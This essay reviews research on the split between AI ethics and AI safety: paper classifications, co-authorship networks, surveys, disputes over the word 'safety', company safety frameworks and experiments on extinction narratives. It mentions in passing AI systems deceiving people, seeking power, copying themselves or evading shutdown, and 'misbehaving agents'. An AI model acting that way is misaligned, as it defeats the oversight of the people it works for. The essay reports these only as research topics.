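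AI ethics scholars and AI safety advocates rarely engage with each other on engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers and none of the 32 confrontational papers deals with making models robust against attack, while a fifth of disengaged papers do. Papers outside the disengaged group are also somewhat more likely than disengaged papers to name discrimination as a risk and less likely to work on methods for reducing it, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

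Confrontational authors seem to know the field they criticise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew up separate lists of the risks and remedies that each field studies. In confrontational ethics papers, 30% of the topics came from the safety lists, compared with 39% in bridging ethics papers and 17% in disengaged ones. Public oversight, which includes subjects such as independent audits and enforceable rules, appears in 13 of the 38 bridging safety papers and 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers, but in only one of the 21 bridging ethics papers. The numbers are small, but they suggest that safety advocates looking for allies on regulation may find them among their critics.

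A second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded each paper's stance on every risk or remedy central to its argument, producing 1,254 records across the 163 papers. The paper endorsed the risk as serious or the remedy as worthwhile in 71% of records, endorsed it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in only 1.4% (17 records).

That is surprisingly few for a group that includes 32 confrontational papers. Their authors may object more to the priority safety researchers give certain dangers than to the claim that those dangers exist. Or the model may have under-recorded flat disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare these labels with independent human judgements, so nobody can yet tell which explanation is right.

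Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the texts of AI safety and AI ethics papers year by year and found that they have grown more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. This could mean that safety researchers are taking up ethical subjects. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh allow that AI writing tools may explain part of the trend, since many scientists now use them and they make papers on any subject sound more alike.

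### Papers are seldom replies to an offer

The four modes describe a paper's attitude to a research field, not its authors' response to a proposal. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* is one of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own examples of confrontation, but it was published before the pause letter. The safety collection also includes a 2011 paper on robots that learn by trial and error, published 12 years before the quarrel began. Because the published shares combine papers from before and after 2023, they cannot be used to tell whether the public offers made confrontation more or less common.

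A paper that doesn't mention AI safety also doesn't show that its author would refuse to work with safety advocates. A researcher who measures the error rates of a face-recognition system has little reason to discuss human extinction, just as a researcher who tests robots has little reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Either might be willing to sign a joint statement if asked. The ethics collection includes Margaret Mitchell's 2019 paper on "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Nobody could have predicted from any score for that paper that she would reject the pause letter in 2023 and later sit on the Council of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

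The clearest answers to the offer, such as the *Stochastic Parrots* authors' statement and Lazar and Nelson's article in *Science*, appeared outside the venues the study covers. Bristow and colleagues trace the quarrel's growing prominence to press coverage, open letters and social media posts, none of which are in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection.

These gaps probably make both fields look more peaceful than they are, because peer reviewers tend to discourage the kind of polemic that gets attention on social media. The effect may be greater on the safety side, where a researcher with a low opinion of AI ethics can write a blog post about it instead of a paper. The actual ratio of confrontation between the fields could therefore be well below four to one, but nobody has classified the posts the way the papers were classified.

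Each percentage also depends on how the field is defined. FAccT and AIES give the ethics collection a clear boundary. The safety collection draws on laboratories' output, so it includes general machine-learning research by people who may not consider themselves safety researchers. Leaving out those papers would raise the share of safety papers that engage with ethics.

### Who writes papers with whom

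Co-authorship shows whom researchers choose to work with, whether or not they discuss the relationship between their fields.

Roytburg and Miller drew their 6,442 papers from a pool of 102,329. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those that were not about either subject. In their network, two authors are linked if they have written a paper together.

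They found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field, linking two safety authors or two ethics authors. This share is a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Of safety authors' links, 73.5% are with other safety authors, and of ethics authors' links, 68.2% are with other ethics authors. Both rates are lower than 83.1% because a link between the fields counts only once in the total but lowers the rate for both fields.

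The two rates imply that for every 100 links between the fields, there are about 277 links between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors. So 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a field. This suggests a strong preference for one's own field, since only about 51% of links would be within a field if authors with these numbers of links had chosen their partners without regard to field.

Its exact strength is less certain, because it depends on how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. They call a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if it matches keywords from only one list, and "mixed" if it matches both. They label each author based on all of that author's papers, and about half of those in the network are mixed. The published rates are consistent with each other only if every author in the calculation counts as either safety or ethics. But leaving out all the mixed authors would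 remove every link between the fields, because coauthors share a paper, and that paper cannot be pure safety for one of them and pure ethics for the other. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side, and their methods section does not explain how.

The keywords are also imprecise. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in nearly any technical paper, so a study of racial bias could be counted as partly a safety paper because it describes how its results were validated. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false-positive rates of 41% and 56%, respectively.

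This is why Roytburg and Miller added the language model. In a sample of 120 decisions, it agreed with one human judge on 109 and with the other on 113. However, they used the model only to choose which papers to keep, and still relied on the keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed.

The totals depend on the researchers' choices. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to help sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and counted 2,182 as safety research. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 pure safety papers and 609 mixed ones in their larger collection. The mixed papers make up 9.5% of the 6,442. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use a stricter standard, which requires an author to connect the two fields' concerns. By that standard, coexisting and bridging papers together make up less than 4% of their collection.

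### Small gaps from chance

Roytburg and Miller also examined how easily one can get from a safety author to an ethics author through a chain of co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben and Ben has written with Chloe, then Ana is two steps from Chloe. To see how much the division between the fields mattered, they kept all the links in place and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors, 1,000 times:

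| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

More than half of the shortest paths between the fields run through the best-connected 1%, who are only about 46 people. The share is nearly as high when the safety and ethics labels are meaningless, because in any network where a few people have a great many collaborators, most short paths run through those people. The division between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points for the top 1%, and less than two for the top 5%. Both gaps are statistically significant, which means that chance alone would seldom produce them, not that they are large.

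Roytburg and Miller call the exchange between the fields "tenuous" because it depends on so few people. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths running through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero, but it also fell to zero when they shuffled the ethics and safety labels. When they removed 200 authors, the top 5%'s share fell by about as much with the real labels as with shuffled ones. The network's fragility therefore has little to do with the split between ethics and safety.

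Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, a little over three-quarters of the share expected by chance. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. A typical ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of a given ethics author. Within seven steps, 33.8% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with an average of 34.8% for pairs within the same field, and the difference is not statistically significant.

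The network supports a narrower claim than the "schism" that Roytburg and Miller describe. Researchers strongly prefer co-authors from their own field, but enough people work with both sides that the fields are not far apart in the wider network. A scholar looking for a co-author in the other field will often have a colleague, or a colleague's colleague, who can introduce them. As with papers, a missing link does not show that anybody refused, because the two researchers may never have met or may have had nothing to write about together.

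### What researchers say keeps them apart

Surveys and interviews can help explain why people stay in their own field, which paper counts cannot. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They mainly studied research with human participants, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork, but also asked how often people collaborated across disciplines.

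They divided the respondents by main research area into 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 governance researchers and 10 researchers in philosophy or ethical theory. The technical researchers collaborated across areas significantly less than the sociotechnical and governance researchers did. This need not contradict Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that safety papers refer to ethics more often than ethics papers refer to safety, because researchers can cite another field without working with its members. The technical group may also include people who don't work on safety, since a computer scientist who tests models for bias might well choose the label "technical".

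Disagreement about how serious the risks are does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least in this group. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate four risks, including biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction caused by AI with misaligned goals. Respondents rated both as more serious than the other two, the loss of programming skills and the decline of minority languages. Ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines.

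The interviewees described more practical problems. One philosopher said that connecting experts on human-centred AI with people interested in the subject "is not easy". Others had supervisors who discouraged them. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and achieving AGI, planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while slipping in topics the student thought important. Only some interviewees had institutions that supported work across disciplines.

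The survey also asked people to rate obstacles from 0 to 4. Lack of time rated highest, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). These ratings concern studies with human participants, so they do not rank what keeps ethics and safety apart. They still matter for joint work, because interviews and fieldwork are more established in ethics research than in safety research, and a safety researcher who wants to adopt such methods must find far more money and time than usual. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant.

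Bo and colleagues recruited survey respondents mainly from people who attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and added others through social media and searches for highly cited authors. People who reject any common cause with AI safety are unlikely to go to a conference devoted to it, so the survey cannot show how many there are. More than nine in ten respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry. The interviewees had volunteered for a further conversation, and Bo and colleagues suspect these volunteers were unusually sympathetic to research with human participants.

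Even these relatively willing researchers had doubts about the joint conference. One sociotechnical researcher thought its attempts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year". A governance researcher thought participation was unbalanced because "the safety groups have money and presence".

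## The charge that safety groups took over the word "safety"

Critics of the safety movement also object to its name. Hardly anyone opposes safety, so whoever defines the word has more influence over which experts officials consult and which harms companies test for. The critics say people worried about extinction took a word that already had a meaning and narrowed it to exclude discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour.

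The charge combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that "safety" had an established meaning in engineering and public protection. The second is that its meaning in AI narrowed to controlling advanced systems and preventing catastrophic misuse. The third is that institutions adopted the narrower meaning. All three could be true even if nobody planned the change.

### What engineers mean by safety

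Engineers had a settled use for the word "safety" long before people worried about language models. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition in safety science as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment. Nobody can remove all risk, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable for a particular machine in a particular setting.

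Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, formalised decisions about risk for nuclear power. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue that AI laboratories and safety organisations have taken over both jobs. They accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing engineers' terms without keeping their requirements.

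Khlaaf and West's clearest example is the "safety case". In engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. Regulators often require one before they approve a system, and it must show that the system meets a threshold fixed in advance. At the strictest of the four levels in one formal scheme, for example, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI laboratories have used the term for arguments that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without setting a numerical threshold or defining a catastrophe. Khlaaf and West fear that military officials who see the familiar term will assume that the system meets military standards.

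They also dismiss worries about a model's own aims as speculative, a view that the recorded cases of misbehaving agents have overtaken.

The history shows that "safety" had an earlier meaning, which AI companies have loosened. It gives less support to ethics scholars' own claim to the word, because the engineers' list of harms did not include discrimination either. Fearnley and Habli treat systemic injustice and existential risk as recent additions to the concept of safety in AI, along with milder harms such as damage to mental wellbeing. They describe the change as "concept creep", a psychologist's term for how words like "bullying" and "trauma" come to cover more kinds of behaviour and less severe ones.

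### Raji and Dobbe's wider view of accidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, used real accidents to argue for a wider meaning of "safety". Their short workshop paper cites nothing newer than 2020, so they probably wrote it before the public quarrel. They took three of the five problems in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and looked for a real failure that matched each one. The 2016 paper defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results".

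In March 2018, a self-driving Uber on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The test driver had been looking at a phone, so the crash also resembled a technical problem that safety researchers call "absent supervision". But Uber did have a way to supervise its drivers. Managers could review their behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but relied on it too much to react.

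A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a breakthrough drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's advice. The project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on a patient.

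Raji and Dobbe also discussed harms that designers can foresee. For example, Netflix held a contest to improve its film recommendations, and subscribers sued because the contest had exposed their viewing records. A company may know that its product harms others and go ahead because it gets the benefits. They therefore wanted safety researchers to look beyond departures from the designer's intent and consider the organisations that run a system and everyone it affects, including badly paid data workers and people whose images companies collect to train facial recognition software.

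The crashes they cite fit the engineers' definition of safety exactly, but extending it to labour and privacy is their own proposal. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report, repeats the criticism and argues that people can design safety into a whole system but never into a model alone.

### How the meaning changed within AI

The claim that the meaning of "AI safety" narrowed assumes that it was once broad. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argues instead that the phrase has referred to catastrophic risks from the start. It cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential early organisation in the field, which justified its research by warning of AI systems whose incentives "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want".

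David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make work on extinction risk respectable by broadening the term to include ordinary matters, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which equated AI safety with "accident risk" in machine learning.

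The broad meaning of "safety" came into wider use. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, described AI safety to its respondents as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions. Of those respondents, 68% wanted the field to give safety higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016, though different definitions may explain part of the increase.

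Some of the people who feared extinction then found the broad meaning a nuisance, and popularised the phrase "AI existential safety" to distinguish their work. Others began to call that work "alignment". Krueger thinks "AI safety" has since come back as shorthand for preventing extinction, although it still covers other concerns. Some safety advocates themselves complain that companies call a model safe when they mean only that it is polite and unbiased.

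Ethics scholars use the narrow meaning too. *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), a review of the ethics literature, treats safety and fairness as separate topics, and associates safety with preventing AI systems from deceiving people, seeking power, copying themselves or evading shutdown.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that many researchers would agree, if asked, that AI safety is about preventing harm from AI in general, but often treat bias and privacy as marginal when they decide what belongs to their field. Wikipedia's article on AI safety contains both meanings. It defines the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

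Bo and colleagues report that safety research has broadened again in response to its critics and now includes more work on governance and whole systems. The meaning of "safety" has therefore narrowed and then widened.

### Silva and Oduro's count of research papers

In November 2026, Silva and a co-author, Serena Oduro of Data & Society, published the most detailed comparison so far of what safety and ethics papers contain. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers using their titles and abstracts. The papers appeared between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics.

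The model gave each paper one of four labels. "Ethics" covered harms to people and groups, including discrimination, and "safety" covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A third label covered work on reliability and explanation, and a fourth covered everything else. In a second pass, the model removed papers that treated ethics or safety as a side issue.

| Measure | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
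|---|---|---|
| Number, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2020 | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Studies human participants | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Draws on audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, but the share of ethics papers did not fall. Silva and Oduro say it stayed between 5% and 7%. Their counts show a modest rise, from 4.6% in 2020 (318 of 6,946 papers) to 6.0% in 2025 (1,213 of 20,160). They also say it "fell to 4.2%" at machine learning and language technology conferences, but their totals put the six-year average there at about 4.1%, so the share ended close to its usual level.

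Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None names Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro interpret this through the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern Western idea of the human takes the white, bourgeois man to represent everyone. They conclude that researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depending on whom it affects rather than how severe it is.

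### Which findings survive the one-label objection

Part of the gap comes from how the papers were sorted. The definitions put discrimination and most work on social bias in language models under ethics, so papers about racial bias had usually been excluded from the safety group before anyone counted how many safety papers mention race. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in their risk policies, and they concede that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction".

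The comparison of 11% with 78% is also lopsided because an abstract did not count as mentioning social harm if it referred only to catastrophic risk or to "harmful content" in general. A paper about stopping terrorists from making a pathogen might therefore not count, although its purpose is to save lives.

Silva and Oduro offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. One is how often safety papers mention race, which does depend on the labels, because they determine which papers are safety papers. The other two hold up better:

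- **Where the papers appeared.** Across both fields, 254 papers focus on race. The three ethics conferences published 55% of them, although they account for only 2.5% of all papers in the study. The four machine-learning conferences published 76.5% of all papers but only 30 of the 254.
- **How the abstracts describe racial harm.** Only three of the 254 use the vocabulary of safety, alone or combined with that of ethics. The model that judged the vocabulary also saw each paper's label, which may have influenced it, but the result is so one-sided that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

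Papers about biased toxicity filters and similar safety measures illustrate the second finding. Several of the 254 report harm to racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but still present it as an ethics problem. The finding does not show that anyone took the word "safety" from these authors, because the study includes no earlier period when they used it.

Because the model applied the same definition to every year, the growth of safety research is also a real finding, but it cannot show that the meaning of "safety" changed. The size of the safety group depends heavily on the definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety research, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% in that class, while the two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro invite readers who prefer a broader definition to add the reliability papers, but they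 do not report what the trend would be with those papers included.

The differences in method probably still hold in part, because the rules sort papers mainly by subject. But a researcher who studies discrimination has more reason to interview people than one who studies a model's internal workings.

Most researchers in the safety group publish on general methods for understanding and shaping models, which complicates the idea that safety research is about catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming (probing a model for harmful behaviour) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers. Control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk together account for only 28 papers, or 1.3%. Researchers may still work on the general methods with catastrophe in mind.

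### The broader picture in *AI Safety for Everyone*

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found a much wider range of safety research than the public debate suggests. They searched two databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential works. Two rounds of screening reduced about 2,800 results to 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed.

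They divided the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples that make a classifier less accurate. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which covers machines tampering with their own reward signals and includes the papers that discuss existential risk directly. The types in between included systems that nobody can monitor properly, robots that explore dangerously while they learn, and deliberate attacks.

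Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary work of keeping technology safe. They agree with the critics that public discussion has narrowed to the risk of extinction, and they think this could turn people who doubt that risk against safety measures in general.

The reviewers' search terms guaranteed some of the breadth. An engineer can make a classifier robust to bad data without thinking of the work as AI safety, although the reviewers excluded papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, just before the growth that Silva and Oduro measured, from 160 safety papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

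The breadth found in the review is also mostly in engineering problems, and none of the eight types is discrimination. The review is therefore a good answer to people who think all safety research is about extinction, but not to people who say safety research neglects racism.

Neither study traces how authors used the word "safety". Silva and Oduro applied one fixed definition to all six years, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied a looser one. A direct test of narrowing would compare the subjects of early and recent papers whose authors call their work "AI safety".

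### Which risks make companies act

AI companies' frontier safety frameworks are the best evidence that institutions adopted the narrow meaning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines these as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and adds that legislation now uses them as a point of reference. A typical framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to seriously help someone make a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further.

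Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. Under a framework without one, a company would not have to act on evidence that its model systematically disadvantages Black job applicants.

They name two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere. NVIDIA's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), lists "at-scale discrimination" among four hazards that the most capable models may present, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and manipulation.

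NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, based on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. An independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve the risk assessment of any model that scores 5, whether or not anyone has found bias in it. Silva and Oduro are therefore not quite right when they write that, under NVIDIA's framework, discrimination leads to mandatory review by an ethics committee. Frontier models score 5 because people could use them in so many ways, though Simkin and colleagues also state that NVIDIA is not currently developing any.

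NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI*, a statement of the company's principles, lists "Nondiscrimination" as a principle separate from "Safety and Security". According to Silva and Oduro, Cohere's framework covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", which includes discriminatory outcomes.

A wider range of company documents gives a different impression than the frameworks alone. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical reports and other documentation for seven series of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, from 2022 to 2025. They found that discrimination and hate speech had always been among the main safety concerns, while cyberattacks and weapons received more attention only in the last two years. The risks the companies had neglected were users' loss of skills and addiction to chatbots.

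Chalkidis and Søgaard used a keyword search and counted any discussion of a risk, test for it or stated intention to reduce it, whether or not the company acted on it. Their findings are therefore compatible with Silva and Oduro's. Companies discuss bias when they describe a model, but few have committed in their frameworks to act on it.

Part of this difference has an innocent explanation. Many countries already outlaw discrimination, and Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies give priority to risks covered by existing rules. A company might reasonably reserve its voluntary thresholds for dangers that the law does not yet address. But discrimination law often holds an employer or landlord responsible for a decision, and a framework could make the developer act earlier. As legislators come to rely on these frameworks, it will matter more that most of them leave out discrimination.

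Governments have used the word both broadly and narrowly, and some now prefer "security".

### Would a broader meaning help?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to adopt the broad meaning of "safety", so that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. They expect this to bring people who study social harms into political discussions about safety. Chen, writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks the word limits what people can demand even when politicians define it broadly.

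Chen borrows an example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. After the Second World War, the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs and spoke of a right to safety, which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence". This implied that violence within the law was legitimate. Reformers tried to modernise the police and make procedures fairer, and Murakawa argues that their work contributed to the later growth of American prisons.

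Chen expects "safe AI" to have a similar effect, allowing activists to demand audits, evaluations and risk reports but making it harder for them to challenge the surveillance and the weakening of workers' power that make AI profitable.

Some later proposals fit this prediction. Nothing on Arnold and Toner's list of common policies, for example, would stop a company from training a model on artists' work. But several groups that use the word "safety" have gone beyond audits and reports by endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes limits on monopolies.

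Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, make a narrower version of the argument, focused on chatbots that seem human. They object that the language of safety presents harm to users as a malfunction or the user's own error, which developers can correct with better engineering or a disclosure. They prefer to talk about accountability and outside regulation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that even their broad definition of "safety" leaves out some subjects. Questions about who has power over AI, and whether that power is legitimate, are not naturally questions about reducing harm. An ethics scholar who adopted their definition could describe work on biased hiring tools as safety research, but would still need another name for work on the power of AI companies.

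### Takeover or drift

Krueger's account of 2015 is the strongest evidence that anyone changed the meaning of "safety" on purpose, because it comes from a member of the community it describes. If it is right, people worried about extinction used the good reputation of ordinary safety work to gain acceptance for their own, which is a kind of co-optation. But that reputation belonged to engineers, not scholars of discrimination, and the strategy broadened the word's meaning. Krueger also presents the account as a personal view of what the community was doing and cites no plan or decision.

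The critics have less evidence of intent. Khlaaf and West say AI developers use engineering terms to signal compliance with standards the developers do not meet, but elsewhere they write that people are weakening safety principles "purposely or inadvertently". *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analyses AI companies' public statements about safety and concludes that they strengthen the companies' own legitimacy. Published statements can show whom a definition benefits, but seldom why a company chose it. Silva and Oduro say it is no accident that the field leaves out anti-Black racism as a topic. They support this with the TESCREAL argument about the field's intellectual ancestry, which is not evidence that anyone decided to leave the topic out.

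The meaning of "safety" could have changed in much the same way without anyone intending it. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to the technology, which created harms that older machines could not cause and that people needed a word for. Specialists also tend to shorten the name of whatever they work on, so "safety" can come to mean "existential safety" among people who discuss little else, and outsiders then learn the short form without its history. Letters and drafts from the people who adopted the phrase around 2015 would be better evidence of their intentions than later recollections.

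## The charge that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Critics also accuse safety advocates of drawing attention away from the harm AI does now. The best-known version is an editorial that *Nature* published in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay critical of the editorial, *Nature*'s editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for serious discussion of actual risks.

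Several AI ethics scholars have argued that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Deborah Raji thought science-fiction stories distracted people from problems they could start solving immediately. Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. Hanna and Bender made the same argument in *Scientific American*. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar whom Häggström quotes, complained that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, ethicists also blamed reporters for inviting such predictions.

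Critics continued to make this charge after the events of 2023. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff argued throughout 2025 that the story of an imminent machine takeover distracts the public and regulators from the growing concentration of economic and computing power.

Blake Richards and three co-authors described how talk of extinction might draw attention from other problems in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. People and institutions can attend to only so much, and they take cues from one another about what matters, so their attention tends to collect in one place. Richards and his co-authors worried mainly that fear of extinction from AI would displace concern about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but the same reasoning applies to other harms from AI.

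### Shares, amounts and what would have happened anyway

Let T be the total attention people give to the dangers of AI, measured, for example, in newspaper articles per month, and let b be the share that goes to present harms. Present harms then receive b × T.

Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, and 60 of them concern present harms. Then warnings of extinction become news, and the total doubles to 200, of which 80 concern present harms. The share for present harms has fallen by a third, from 60% to 40%, even though the number of articles about them has risen by a third, so a critic can correctly cite the first change and a safety advocate the second.

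With that drop in share, the number of articles on present harms rises only if the total grows by more than half. If the total had reached 130, present harms would have received 52 articles, and both the share and the number of articles would support the critic's charge. In Häggström's fixed pool, the total cannot grow, so any loss of share is also a loss of articles.

Crowding out, however, means that present harms got less coverage than they would have without the warnings, and neither figure measures that. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would have made AI a bigger story even without the open letters. If there would have been 180 articles anyway, with 60% on present harms, then 108 would have covered those harms, and the warnings reduced that number by 28, to 80. If there would have been only 110 articles, then 66 would have covered present harms, and the warnings added 14, which also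 makes 80.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by feeding hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. The paper grants that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

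The events of 2023 came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date on the pause letter.

### What reading about extinction does to people's worries

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who hears the warning. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans.

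One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI, including existential risks and immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The "capability" question was how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this mixed two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

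The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk. The adjusted p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
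| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without making them consistently less worried about immediate risks. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on worry about immediate risks are positive, though only the one from the first experiment is clearly distinguishable from chance. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whatever they had read.

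One result gives the critics weak support. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce this result. Its published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a drop as large as the earlier one but not a small one. It also had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect confined to Britain.

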